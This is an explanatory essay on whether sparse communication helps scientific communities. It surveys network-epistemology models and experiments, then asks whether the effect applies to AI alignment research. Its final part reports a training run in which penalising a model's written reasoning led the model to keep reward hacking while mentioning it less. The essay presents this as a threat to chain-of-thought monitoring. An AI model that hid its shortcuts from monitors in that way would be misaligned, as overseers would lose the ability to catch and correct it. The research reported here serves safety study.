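Rosenstock and colleagues draw a modest conclusion about real science. They first ask what a model like Zollman's is for. Some models need only show that something is possible. For example, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that a linguistic convention can't arise unless people already have one, and Brian Skyrms answered with models in which simple learning produces a convention without an earlier one. One working example is enough to settle that kind of dispute, even if its settings are very specific.

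They think Zollman's model serves a different purpose, which is to describe something that might happen in actual research communities and so give people a reason to look for it. Zollman told them in correspondence that he sees it roughly the same way. They argue that, for this purpose, it matters whether the result survives changes to the model. If it does, it probably applies to many communities, even though nobody knows exactly which version of the model fits them. If it doesn't, one needs an independent reason to think that a given community meets the conditions under which the result holds.

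The effect of sparse communication isn't very robust to such changes, so they are "to some degree" less confident that it matters in real communities, though they caution against overstating this. They note that a model by Patrick Grim shows a similar effect and that two experiments with people offer some support. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, they again found that differences between networks faded as the options became easier to tell apart.

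Rosenstock and colleagues were harsher in the abstract of their 2016 preprint, where they called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". They left that verdict out of the published abstract, but they still argue in the article that a community with a hard problem has better remedies than ignoring good data. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, likewise treat lower connectivity as only one of several ways to avoid settling too early.

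Philosophers disagree about how much support this kind of robustness analysis provides. Richard Levins, Michael Weisberg and others think a result gains support when it holds across many versions of a model. Nancy Cartwright and others deny this. Rosenstock and colleagues side with Levins and Weisberg, and their conclusion about real communities depends on that choice, though their finding about the model does not.

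The share of a modeller's grid in which the effect appears also isn't the share of scientific problems in which it would appear. The modeller chose to stop the grid at a success rate of 0.7, and a finer grid around 0.501 would have made the effect look common. Real problems aren't spread evenly over such a grid either. Researchers quickly settle questions on which the evidence is clear, so the ones still in dispute tend to be hard. The effect is therefore more relevant to current disputes than its small share of the grid suggests.

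But the same argument doesn't justify assuming that a particular dispute is hard in the required sense, with a small payoff gap and noisy data. People may instead disagree for years because they have different aims or because nobody has run the informative experiment. A community can't know its payoff gap in advance, since that is what it is trying to find out. It can estimate how many people are working on the question and how much evidence they gather before they reconsider. The number of people is more useful, because it caps the possible benefit of sparse communication even if the gap is unknown, provided that opinions start out as widely spread as they do in the model.

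## The case that the result depends on how scientists are modelled

Rosenstock and colleagues varied the parameters of Zollman's model but kept his agents the same. Other modellers have changed the agents, and in several of their models sparse communication brings no benefit or does harm, even though the problem starts out as hard as Zollman's.

### Researchers who try the option they think worse

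Agents in Zollman's model always choose the option they currently think better. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) drops this rule. Each agent usually chooses whichever of two options has paid better on average in her own and her neighbours' results, but with a small probability, her exploration rate, she tries the other. The payoffs also differ from those in the earlier models. The worse option always pays 0, while the better one pays 1 on average with a standard deviation of 9, so it often pays less than 0.

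Kummerfeld and Zollman compared cycles and complete networks of eight agents. The cycle earned more when agents rarely explored, as Zollman's earlier work would suggest, but the complete network earned more when they explored a lot. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model for 1,000 rounds of 50 trials each, using one exploration rate from each side of this reversal. The cycle did better at a rate of 0.05 and the complete network at 0.35.

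A short calculation suggests why. If all eight agents wrongly think the better option is worse, then at an exploration rate of 0.05 they run an average of 0.4 batches on it per round, compared with 7.6 if they all favoured it. Their mistake reduces the evidence about that option by a factor of 19. At a rate of 0.35, they run 2.8 batches instead of 5.2, a reduction of less than half. At this higher rate, data that could correct a shared error keep arriving, and it helps the agents to see all of them.

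How much agents explore determines which network does better, but the choice of network matters much only when the options are hard to tell apart. At the original settings, about 22% of batches of the better option lose money and so make it look like the worse one. Rosenstock and colleagues raised its average payoff in steps from 1 to 4 and also tried a smaller standard deviation of 3, and the differences between the networks shrank at both exploration rates. With an average payoff of 4, fewer than one batch in a thousand is misleading, even at the larger standard deviation.

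These simulations score a community by its average payoff over all rounds and agents, so each round spent on the worse option lowers the score. Agents with an exploration rate of 0.35 use the worse option in 35% of rounds even after they have learned which one it is. The reversal is a reason for communities that already explore a lot to share their results, but not a reason to explore that much.

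Kummerfeld and Zollman mainly asked how much scientists explore when nobody tells them to. Each scientist would rather leave the risky work to others and learn from the results. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that scientists left to themselves can be inefficient, and that actively encouraging unpopular, risky research would sometimes help.

### Researchers who wait before switching

Zollman had already found that the cycle can lose its advantage when scientists' starting beliefs are very hard to change. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, studied a milder kind of resistance, in which simulated researchers update on the evidence as usual but are slow to change what they work on.

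Frey and Šešelja describe the set-up in a companion paper, *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models of Scientific Inquiry?* (2018). They started from Zollman's 2010 model, with 4 to 11 researchers, 1,000 trials per round and success rates of 0.5 and 0.499. They then let the success rates change, on the grounds that work on a good theory tends to become more fruitful and work on a bad one less so. Every 100 rounds, the better theory's rate moves a thousandth of the remaining distance towards 1, and the worse theory's moves a thousandth of the remaining distance towards 0. After k such steps, the gap between them is

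1 − 0.999^(k + 1)

The gap is 0.001 at the start, about 0.011 by round 1,000 and about 0.025 by round 2,400. Rosenstock and colleagues found no Zollman effect at a gap of 0.025 with ten agents and batches of this size. The inquiry therefore begins as hard as Zollman's and gradually becomes easy.

It also means that no mistake is permanent. If everyone adopts the worse theory, its results get worse until the abandoned theory looks better again. Frey and Šešelja, who therefore couldn't count failures as Zollman had, measured how long a community took to settle on the better theory for good. A premature consensus shows up in this measure as a delay.

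Within this set-up they tested three further changes, alone and in combination:

- Under "rational inertia", a researcher switches only after the rival theory has looked better to her for ten rounds. Frey and Šešelja defend this as reasonable behaviour, since early evidence can't settle a hard question and changing theories means acquiring new skills and equipment.
- Under a margin, the rival counts as better only if her estimate of its success rate is higher by 0.1.
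- Under critical interaction, hearing unexpectedly good results from the rival camp pushes her own theory's success rate a small extra step, upwards if her theory is the better one and downwards if it is the worse one. Criticism helps a good theory improve and exposes a bad one sooner.

They ran each scenario 10,000 times, for up to 100,000 rounds. The cycle beat the complete network only when researchers had neither inertia nor a margin. With either of them, the complete network did as well or better. Critical interaction alone did not let it catch up, as Šešelja (2022) notes in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models of Scientific Inquiry?*

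The margin works because it is much larger than the noise. The success rate in a batch of 1,000 trials typically varies by about 0.016, so once researchers have data on both theories, an unlucky batch almost never moves an estimate by 0.1. Frey and Šešelja report that communities with the margin never agreed on the wrong theory in runs that began with researchers working on both theories.

But the margin is also a hundred times the initial gap. If the success rates had stayed at 0.5 and 0.499, as in Zollman's model, researchers on opposite sides would never have agreed. Here they can agree only because the success rates drift apart, and the true gap doesn't reach 0.1 until about round 10,500. Requiring such a large margin would be a poor remedy in a field where the evidence never becomes clearer. A ten-round wait doesn't have that drawback, because even a small lead will eventually last ten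 rounds.

With inertia but no critical interaction, complete networks still spent more time than cycles in agreement on the wrong theory. They can nonetheless finish no later than cycles overall, because the total also includes the time a community needs to reunite around the better theory after noticing its error. With both inertia and criticism, communities spent very little time in agreement on the wrong theory in either network, and slightly less in the complete one.

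Frey and Šešelja also used the model to reconsider the peptic ulcer case. They looked for runs in which researchers pursued both theories for at least two-thirds of the inquiry and agreed on the wrong one for the rest, roughly matching 30 years of consensus on acid in a search that lasted 90 years or more. About 7% of cycle runs fitted this pattern (21,705 of 309,932), but only 0.6% of complete-network runs did (1,802 of 310,010), because researchers in that network seldom pursued both theories for so long. Frey and Šešelja concluded that wide sharing was unlikely to be the cause and that a lack of criticism or caution was more plausible. Their timeline comes from the conventional history, which Šešelja later helped to overturn with Radomski and Naumann. The exercise is more useful as an example of how to compare a model with a historical case than as an explanation of what happened to ulcer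 research.

### Objections that an isolated group never hears

In a bandit model, all evidence consists of successes and failures. But scientists also criticise one another's work, and a criticism can lose its force when somebody answers it. *Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) models this kind of exchange.

In Borg and colleagues' model, a theory is a branching set of arguments, each standing for a hypothesis that agents can investigate. Agents begin at the root of a theory and discover further arguments as they work. Investigating one argument fully takes 30 rounds, which Borg and colleagues interpret as 30 days of research. Agents also discover attacks, which are conflicts between arguments in rival theories. When an agent finds an attack on her own argument, she looks for a defence.

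An argument is defended if nothing attacks it, or if its own theory contains defended arguments that attack each of its attackers. Every few rounds, an agent counts the defended arguments she knows of in each theory and switches if her own theory has fallen too far behind the best one.

One discovery can change this count a great deal. Borg and colleagues give an example with seven arguments divided among three theories. At first, the only defended argument an agent knows of is f, which belongs to the first theory. It attacks b, an argument in the second theory, and the agent knows of nothing that answers this attack. She then learns that a, another argument in the second theory, attacks f. This defends b, which defends a from one of its attackers. The theory's third argument is defended by a and defends a from another attacker. The second theory now has three defended arguments and the first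 has none. An agent who hasn't learned that a attacks f still prefers the first theory, which is the right choice given what she knows.

More connected communities were more likely to settle on the best theory under a variety of conditions. Šešelja, who co-designed the model, gives two reasons. Agents who work on one theory also learn about its rivals, because an attack involves both. An agent who knows only part of the debate can easily judge a theory sound because she hasn't heard the objections to it. Agents in sparse networks miss more of this information. The model thus includes the scrutiny that Radomski and colleagues found missing from Zollman's.

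The design does favour communication. Borg and colleagues define the best theory as the one whose arguments can all be defended, so an agent who knew every argument and attack would identify it correctly. Zollman's agents can know every result produced so far and still be wrong, because those results may be misleading by chance. The argumentation model therefore shows that sparse communication carries a risk that bandit models leave out, but it doesn't show how that risk compares with the risk of misleading data, which its agents never face.

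Rosenstock and colleagues mention a bandit model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which dense networks also did better. Some agents in the model are biased and try only to win the community over to their own view. Here, too, more contact with others may help to correct errors that some participants introduce.

### Sharing data, opinions and verdicts

Zollman's agents share raw results, but scientists often share conclusions instead. Models in which agents share conclusions can give very different answers. Assaad (2025), in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, compared several kinds of communication in a single simulation.

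Ten agents try to find out whether a hypothesis is true, and each receives one piece of evidence in each of 100 rounds. Assaad varied the probability that a piece of evidence supports the right answer from 0.51, for a very hard question, to 0.9. The same evidence goes to four copies of the community. In the first, agents keep their evidence to themselves. In the second, they pass the raw evidence to their neighbours. In the third, each agent's opinion is an equal mix of what her own evidence supports and her neighbours' average opinion. In the fourth, agents only say whether they believe the hypothesis, and their neighbours treat each statement as one more piece of evidence.

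When agents interpreted evidence correctly, sharing raw data gave the most accurate beliefs, followed by averaging. Bare statements of belief, which Assaad calls testimony, generally left a community worse off than no communication. Many communities that used testimony ended up almost certain of the wrong answer.

This can happen because the model's agents count every report as fresh evidence, even when the reports go back to the same observations. Suppose there are ten agents with eight neighbours each, and in the first round six of them get evidence that points the wrong way. On the hardest questions, there is about a 35% chance that at least six do. Those six report that the hypothesis is false, and the other four report that it is true. After counting the reports they hear, all ten lean towards "false". Soon each agent is hearing about eight reports of "false" per round, all going back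 to the first ten observations, and her one new piece of evidence can't outweigh them.

A well-connected community can also agree too early without anyone abandoning an option. According to Assaad, earlier testimony models led Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson to advise scientists to "Publish Late, Publish Rarely!" In models where agents average their opinions, by contrast, more communication tends to improve both agreement and accuracy. Assaad argues that such models reach conflicting conclusions because they use "communication" to mean different activities.

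Assaad's results don't directly test the Zollman effect. The published figures average over networks in which agents have between two and eight neighbours, so they don't show whether dense or sparse networks did better. The agents also don't choose which option to test. Evidence about the hypothesis arrives in every round whatever they believe, so a community can't stop getting evidence by giving up on the hypothesis. This is why sharing raw data can be so clearly beneficial here without contradicting Zollman.

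### Agents who hold two theories at once

A bandit agent's opinion about the new drug is a single number, her credence. A scientist choosing between theories has at least two kinds of opinion, one about what each theory predicts and one about which theory is more likely to be right. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, modelled the two separately.

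Their example is the eighteenth-century dispute about combustion. One theory held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston and should get lighter, while the rival theory held that they take up oxygen and should get heavier. Each agent has a set of predictions for each theory and a weight for how strongly she favours that theory. She can share the predictions, the weights or both.

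In one experiment, 24 agents first saw evidence that materials lose mass, and came to favour phlogiston. After 80 rounds, the evidence reversed. Four agents got clear evidence of the change, and the other twenty got only very weak evidence. When agents shared their weights, the twenty came to favour oxygen. When they shared only predictions, the twenty had still not fully switched to oxygen after 600 rounds, and they moved more slowly than agents who shared nothing. An agent can learn what the oxygen theory predicts without learning that the evidence has started to favour it.

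Sharing verdicts therefore helped these communities, although it harmed Assaad's. The update rules account for the difference. In Hallgren and colleagues' model, an agent's new log-odds in favour of oxygen are

0.98 × her own log-odds + 0.02 × the network's average + her new evidence

In a complete network, the sharing step moves agents' opinions closer together but leaves the community's average opinion unchanged, so only evidence can change it. In Assaad's testimony model, agents add every report to what they already believe, and a community can become certain just by exchanging reports. Whether sharing opinions is safe depends on whether recipients treat them as opinions or as new data.

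Hallgren and colleagues also compared networks and found that support for oxygen spread fastest in the complete network and in a wheel with a well-informed agent at its hub. In the cycle, support was still rising when the runs ended.

The model leaves out the problem that makes sparse networks useful in Zollman's. Agents don't choose their experiments, and both theories make predictions about the same observations. Every informative result therefore bears on both theories, and neither can fall out of consideration because nobody tests it. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether it helps to keep a theory that is out of favour, and they suggest letting agents choose experiments as a next step. Their model does show how much a choice between two drugs simplifies a choice between theories. A single measurement of mass can count for one theory and against the other,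 which no result with the old drug can do.

### The conditions that remain

Šešelja draws much of this work together in a revised version of Zollman's claim. A high degree of information flow can lead a scientific community to abandon the better of two hypotheses too early, provided that

- the inquiry is difficult;
- nothing else keeps the community's views diverse, such as extreme starting beliefs or a tendency to stick with one's hypothesis;
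- work on one hypothesis gives no insight into its rivals, which is the assumption of a strict trade-off;
- and "potentially some additional assumptions" hold.

The difficulty condition comes from the parameter sweep by Rosenstock and colleagues. The diversity condition also has good support, because in closely related models the cycle lost its advantage when agents were stubborn (Zollman) or cautious (Frey and Šešelja). Jonard and colleagues extend this work by comparing network density with community size, the strength of prior beliefs, adaptive methods of learning and weak ties.

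The evidence for the trade-off condition is harder to interpret. Šešelja cites Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, in which agents occasionally gather information about the rival hypothesis. They do so by trying the rival option, and a trial of one option still gives them no information about the other. The model therefore relaxes the rule that agents always choose what looks best, but keeps the strict trade-off. The argumentation model does relax the trade-off, but it also replaces random data with arguments, and we can't tell from its results alone which change mattered more. A stronger reason to accept the condition is Zollman's observation that communities in his model get permanently stuck only if it holds.

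Šešelja counts Lazer and Friedman's search model, later models of the same type, and some laboratory experiments as support for Zollman's result. But she points out that all of them build in a trade-off between exploring new possibilities and exploiting known ones, so they can't show that the result would hold without that trade-off.

Sparse communication could lose its advantage in a field that failed to meet just one of these conditions. For example, a small community with a very hard problem might gain nothing from sharing less if its members were reluctant to change projects, or if each project regularly produced evidence about the others. The last item also leaves the list open-ended, because modellers find such conditions by changing assumptions one at a time and there are many they haven't yet changed.

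### What a merely possible case can show

According to Šešelja, Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman argued in 2021 that a model meant to illustrate a possibility need not be validated, that is, tested for how well it matches its real-world subject. Plausibility arguments and stylised historical examples can justify it instead. On this view, Zollman's original simulation succeeded if it showed that more communication among rational scientists can make them less reliable.

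Šešelja's answer depends on what kind of possibility such a model establishes. She distinguishes two kinds of explanation of the form "this could happen because of that". In the first, the modeller can state the conditions under which the cause would have the effect, even if nobody knows whether a particular community meets them. In the second, which she calls epistemically opaque, those conditions are unknown. When a simple model first appears, it usually provides only the second kind. It shows that a result is logically possible, but it is not a reliable guide to, for example, what would happen if a particular group of scientists shared less.

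Frey and Šešelja had made the point more sharply with a parody by the economist Paul Pfleiderer. His model of drinking leaves out liver disease, drunk driving, lost jobs and every other consequence of alcohol except the pleasant feeling. Under those assumptions, people should drink during all their waking hours. That conclusion could hold in a world where alcohol had no other consequences, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to drink. Frey and Šešelja concluded that the network models of the time were useful for exploring ideas but did not yet explain anything about real science.

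The parody is unfair to Zollman's model in one respect. It is obvious that drinking would be harmless if it had no harmful effects, whereas Zollman's model is a counterexample to something many people assumed, that scientists who share all their evidence must do at least as well as scientists who don't. In another article, *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, Šešelja accepts that this makes the model a valuable contribution to the theory of scientific rationality, whatever its relation to actual science.

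Mayo-Wilson and Zollman can defend the simulation as a counterexample without any data on real communities. But Šešelja's demand is reasonable when someone advises a particular field to share fewer results, because that advice is a claim about what would happen there. The adviser would need evidence about how the field's researchers choose their projects, what they learn from them, and how hard their problem is.

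## Tests with recorded contacts, groups of people and AI agents

The results so far come from simulated researchers on networks that a modeller designed. Some later studies replace the designed network with a record of who contacted whom, or the simulated researchers with human participants or language models that propose their own hypotheses.

### Recorded phone contacts

Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, ran Zollman's 2007 model on a network built from phone records. The NetSense project had logged the calls and text messages of about 180 university students, and Michalski and colleagues used 110 days from the first semester. A call or message links two students, and the link lapses after about three days without further contact. On an average day, 148 students had at least one link and there were 157 links in all, so these students averaged about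 two neighbours each, as in a cycle.

Each simulated student ran 10 trials per round, and the new option's success rate took nine values from 0.5001 to 0.55. The simulation allowed 91 rounds for each recorded day, or about 10,000 in total. Michalski and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times. For comparison, they also ran the model on fixed networks of 148 agents, including a complete network and a cycle, and on a snapshot of the students' network from a single day.

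The Zollman effect appeared, but it was tiny in a community this large. Only the complete network agreed on the worse option, and only in isolated runs on the harder problems. This is roughly what the model's mathematics predicts. In a complete network of 148 agents, the failure rate can't exceed 1/147, or about seven runs in 1,000, and it is well below that on easier problems.

The students' network never agreed on the worse option, but it was less likely than most of the fixed networks to agree on the better one, and it was always the slowest. Even when the new option succeeded 55% of the time, the network needed nearly 1,500 rounds, or about 16 recorded days. An undecided agent testing that option alone would need only about 23 rounds to reach a credence of 0.99, the study's threshold. Most of the delay must have come from waiting for people to get back in touch.

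The main problem was fragmentation. A small group with no links to anyone else can lose confidence in the new option, and then nobody can correct it. By the formula for small communities, an isolated pair with a hard problem ends up with the worse option about half the time, so five such pairs would all get it right in only about 3% of runs. These fragments never reconnected in the single-day snapshot, so the whole community was very unlikely to agree. In the changing network, students who made new contacts took their evidence with them and could win over a group that had given up on the new option. A cycle connects everyone with few links, but a real community that cuts back on communication may split into fragments.

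On the hardest problems, many communities ran out of time. At a success rate of 0.5001, 10,000 rounds of testing by all 148 agents would raise the log-odds by only about 1.2 on average, but an undecided agent needs a rise of 4.6 to reach a credence of 0.99.

The contacts in this study are real, but the simulated students follow Zollman's rules, so the study can't show whether people would abandon an option as readily as his agents do. Students' phone contacts are also a poor guide to how results spread in a research field, where people read papers by authors they have never spoken to.

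### People searching for solutions

Most of the experiments with people use search problems, as in Lazer and Friedman's model. In a series by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, participants guessed numbers, received a score for each guess, and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Their 2005 conference paper reported that when the scores rose towards a single best number, groups found it fastest if everyone saw all the guesses and scores. The journal article, *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), adds that members tended to settle on similar answers even when an equally good alternative existed. In a press release on Newswise, Goldstone said that on harder problems the best groups had a "small world" network, with mostly local links and a few long ones, because different cliques could pursue different answers.

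Difficulty matters in these experiments too, but here a problem is hard because good answers lie in several separate places, rather than because two options are nearly equal and the data are noisy.

A hard search problem isn't enough to make sparse networks better, though. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem. They found that "efficient networks", meaning those that spread information quickly, "perform unambiguously better than inefficient networks", in contrast to earlier research that had found slower communication can help with problems that need a long search.

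Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, use a simulation with 16 agents to suggest how the conflicting results might be reconciled. Each agent has one of 100 skills, which lets it see some solutions that others in its position would miss. An agent can copy the best solution among its neighbours, or it can collaborate, which means keeping its own solution and learning what its neighbours' skills reveal about the solutions around it. Agents that mostly copied did better in a line, where each has at most two neighbours, than in a complete network, but agents that mostly collaborated did better in the complete network.

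Collaboration of this kind loosens the strict trade-off, because a colleague with a different specialty can tell an agent something useful about her own line of work. The simulation therefore fits Šešelja's trade-off condition, but it is weaker as an explanation of the experiments. Akçakır and colleagues infer from the success of dense networks that participants did more than copy, but they didn't observe anyone doing so. They call for an experiment that restricts people to copying.

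Brackbill and Centola had already run a similar experiment in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020). They gave prediction problems to 180 data scientists and statisticians in groups of 10 or 20. In one problem, participants forecast a company's weekly sales by choosing which of 14 variables to include in a model, which allows 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy somebody else's model. Participants in dense groups saw the four best models in the whole group, and those in sparse groups saw the models of their four nearest neighbours.

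After the first round, the dense groups' average score was 69% better than the sparse groups'. By the end, the sparse group had won in all eight paired trials, which would happen by chance one time in 256. The sparse group found the best possible model in four trials, and no dense group found it. Members of both groups explored equally often, but the sparse groups discovered 36% more distinct models because their members weren't all adjusting the same one.

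The competition gave participants strong reasons to copy early. A leader board showed them who was ahead, and the software undid any change that made a model worse. Participants therefore could not persist with an approach that looked worse for the moment, as a scientist can. They also learned almost at once how good a model was and lost nothing by switching, whereas a researcher may wait years to find out whether an approach works and may have to learn new skills to switch.

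Work by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) suggests that separation can also help when lines of work are useful to each other. According to *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, groups that accumulated knowledge independently before pooling it produced successful combinations that never appeared in fully connected groups. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes the same benefit and cites modelling in which an intermediate number of links worked best, since groups with too few links never combine their discoveries. Sparse communication can therefore help even without the strict trade-off that is necessary for the permanent failure in Zollman's model. In the experiment, the benefit also depended on the groups eventually sharing what they knew.

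None of these search tasks tests Zollman's main worry, that unlucky data misleads people. *Local Signals, Global Stakes* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with noisy information, in which participants shared goals but got information only locally. They agreed on the correct action less often in larger networks with fewer local links and unevenly distributed signals. Small groups held on to wrong beliefs, much like the isolated fragments in the NetSense simulation.

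### Language models looking for scientific laws

In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked teams of language models to find the formula behind a set of numbers. Half of the 100 problems were rearranged physics equations and half were synthetic. Each team had five agents, all running Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote a short argument and proposed one formula. The agents saw either no colleagues' proposals, one colleague's (a ring), those that passed through a central agent (a star), or everyone's (a complete network).

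Shi and colleagues measured each formula's error on data the agents had never seen. Their score, Q, rises by 1 for every tenfold reduction in error. The table compares each network's average score with that of a team without communication. It does this first for teams that submit whichever formula from all ten rounds best fits the training data, and then for teams that can choose only from the last round's formulas. The final column shows how many different forms of equation a team typically proposed.

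| Communication | Q, best of all rounds (95% interval) | Q, last round only (95% interval) | Median number of distinct forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Ring | −0.33 (−0.49 to −0.18) | −0.39 (−0.59 to −0.21) | 2 |
| Star | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.13) | −0.48 (−0.82 to −0.22) | 5 |
| Complete | +0.10 (−0.08 to +0.34) | −0.75 (−1.56 to −0.25) | 7 |

When teams could choose from all rounds, the ring had roughly twice the error of a team without communication. The star and the complete network may have done slightly better or slightly worse than a team without communication. The ring also did worse than the complete network on both halves of the problem set, which is the reverse of the Zollman effect. On a subset of 41 problems, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did worse in a ring than without communication.

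The complete network looks much worse if only its last round counts. On some problems, its agents had found a much better formula earlier but later dropped it. The median difference is only 0.006, so a few problems account for most of the loss. A research field keeps a record of its old ideas, but this helps only if researchers go back to them.

The largest gain came from using more independent agents. Ten agents with five rounds each scored 0.70 higher than one agent with fifty rounds and had about a fifth of the error. The ten agents also had more fresh starts and shorter histories, so the comparison can't show which of these differences helped.

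The data don't support lost diversity as the explanation for the ring's poor results, although its agents proposed the fewest forms of equation. If lost diversity were the reason, a team should do worst on the problems where communication reduced the variety of its equations most. The correlation between the change in variety and the change in score was −0.02 for the ring, 0.08 for the complete network and 0.26 for the star. Shi and colleagues had decided to pursue the explanation only if all three correlations were clearly positive, and only the star's was.

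Shi and colleagues then broke their own rule and ran one more test, which they report as a deviation. They checked whether the link between variety and score ran in opposite directions depending on whether a team's most common formula was also its best, since opposite links could cancel out in the overall correlation. The test found no such difference. They conclude that their data neither support nor refute the diversity explanation.

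This ring is a poor model of Zollman's cycle. Each agent reads one colleague instead of two, and the agents take turns, so an idea can pass through the whole team in one round. In the complete network, agents see only what their colleagues wrote in the previous round. Although the ring is sparse, it therefore lacks the slow spread of ideas that protects Zollman's cycle.

The agents also ran no experiments. They started with five rows of data, received no more, and never learned how well their formulas fitted. Dropping a good formula therefore didn't cut off further evidence for it, whereas dropping a good option in a bandit community would. The small model was also weak at the task. Even ten independent agents beat a constant prediction on only 38 of the 100 problems. Today's best models might respond quite differently to other agents' ideas.

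*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (Das and Roy, 2026) compared five network shapes on reasoning and knowledge questions, usually with teams of four agents and three rounds of discussion. Accuracy rose in all five. The complete and hierarchical networks gained most and the ring and sparse networks improved more gradually, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped considerably. We would expect this early on even if Zollman is right, because his complete networks also learn faster. Three rounds are too few to show whether slower teams would eventually be more reliable. The networks' structures also differed little, since a ring of four agents lacks only two of the six possible links.

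Das and Roy also varied which agents had the most influence. On a test of knowledge across many subjects, accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points when the most competent agents had the most influence and fell by 5.4 when the least competent did. Agents accepted weak, incorrect evidence 42% of the time when it came from a high-status source and 16% when it came from a low-status one. Zollman's agents give a result the same weight whoever produced it, so his model can't represent this source of error.

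A closer test of the bandit model would let agents choose between two methods, give them noisy results only for the methods they try, and run for hundreds of rounds. Language models could complete such an experiment quickly, but they may not give up on a method for the same reasons that human researchers do.

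## Whether evidence separates rival alignment agendas

The network models apply to alignment research only if it is hard, but not impossible, to learn which agenda is better. In the bandit model, how hard this is depends on the payoff gap and the batch size. People who write about alignment have mentioned the Zollman effect in passing, but nobody appears to have estimated either number for the field. The mapping below is therefore original, and its figures are illustrative.

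### What would count as a trial

In the drug example, a patient's recovery is both what the clinician wants and what she learns from. In alignment research the two come apart. Researchers want very capable AI systems to do what people intend, and they cannot yet observe whether an agenda will achieve that. They can observe whether one of its methods works on a test. The terms of the model could then have these meanings:

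- A trial is a piece of work that could turn out well or badly for an agenda, such as a project that tries out a new way of detecting when a model lies.
- A success is a result in the agenda's favour. For example, the method beats the best existing alternative on a test that the researchers chose beforehand.
- The payoff is the amount by which work on the agenda lowers the chance that a very capable system does serious harm its developers never intended.

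The gap g is the difference between two agendas' success rates, and the batch size n is the number of trials a research group finishes before it reconsiders what to work on. As in Zollman's 2010 version, nobody knows any of the success rates in advance.

The size of n depends on what counts as a trial. A group might collect 1,000 responses from a model, carry out 16 training runs or finish four projects before it reconsiders. For each case, the table shows the gap at which one batch would be as informative as 1,000 trials at a gap of 0.025. Rosenstock and colleagues found no Zollman effect among ten agents with those settings. The table uses the earlier ratio of information to luck, about 2g√n, with a correction for large gaps.

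| What counts as a trial | Assumed batch size | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| One response from a model | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| One training run | 16 | 18 points |
| One research project | 4 | 31 points |
| One use of a system that nobody has built | 0 | No gap is large enough |

Suppose projects in one agenda succeed 60% of the time and projects in its rival 50%. With four projects per batch, g²n is 0.04, which lies between Zollman's original setting of 0.001 and 0.1, where the cycle's lead had fallen below 2 points. A researcher who started undecided would need results from about 27 projects in the better agenda to reach a credence of 0.9. A ten-point difference is hard to see when each trial is a project, though it would be obvious within an afternoon if every response from a model were a fair trial of the agenda.

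### Questions that one experiment can nearly settle

Many questions about present models can be answered quickly, and the effects are large. A recent example is about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought often mentions the shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

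During training, the model wrote less about reward hacking without appearing to do less of it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features are a good guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

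Suppose that each of those two percentages comes from a sample of 100 hacks. The difference between them is 25.2 points, and its standard error is

√(0.112 × 0.888/100 + 0.364 × 0.636/100) ≈ 0.058

or 5.8 points. The difference is therefore more than four standard errors, which chance in the sampling would almost never produce. Even 21 hacks from each end of the run would have put it at two standard errors. A community that faced a problem this easy would solve it in any network.

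But all the hacks come from one training run. A second run with a different random starting point might have ended at a different rate, and more samples from the first run can't show how different. If the change typically varied by 10 points from run to run, the standard error would double to 11.5 points and the result would drop to 2.2 standard errors. Unlimited samples from the same run would raise that only to 2.5, while spreading the same 100 samples over four runs would raise it to 3.3. The number of runs is usually a better measure of sample size than the number of responses when the question is what training does to models.

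For comparison, Google hid the reasoning in a similar run, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the main run. However, each run is a single case, and the main run was small and contributed to no production model.

The experiment shows that penalising a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide its shortcuts, and Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't deliberately penalise reasoning. The result also matters for chain-of-thought monitoring, an agenda in which people or other models read the reasoning to catch misbehaviour, because developers now know one way to ruin it. It doesn't show whether monitoring is more promising than, say, inspecting the model's internal activity.

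Researchers can also compare methods quickly when they share a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Agents with the tool outperformed the baselines on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

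Even a large difference can go unnoticed when nobody has built a test for it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling its own chain of thought than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability didn't exist yet.

### The changing verdicts on sparse autoencoders

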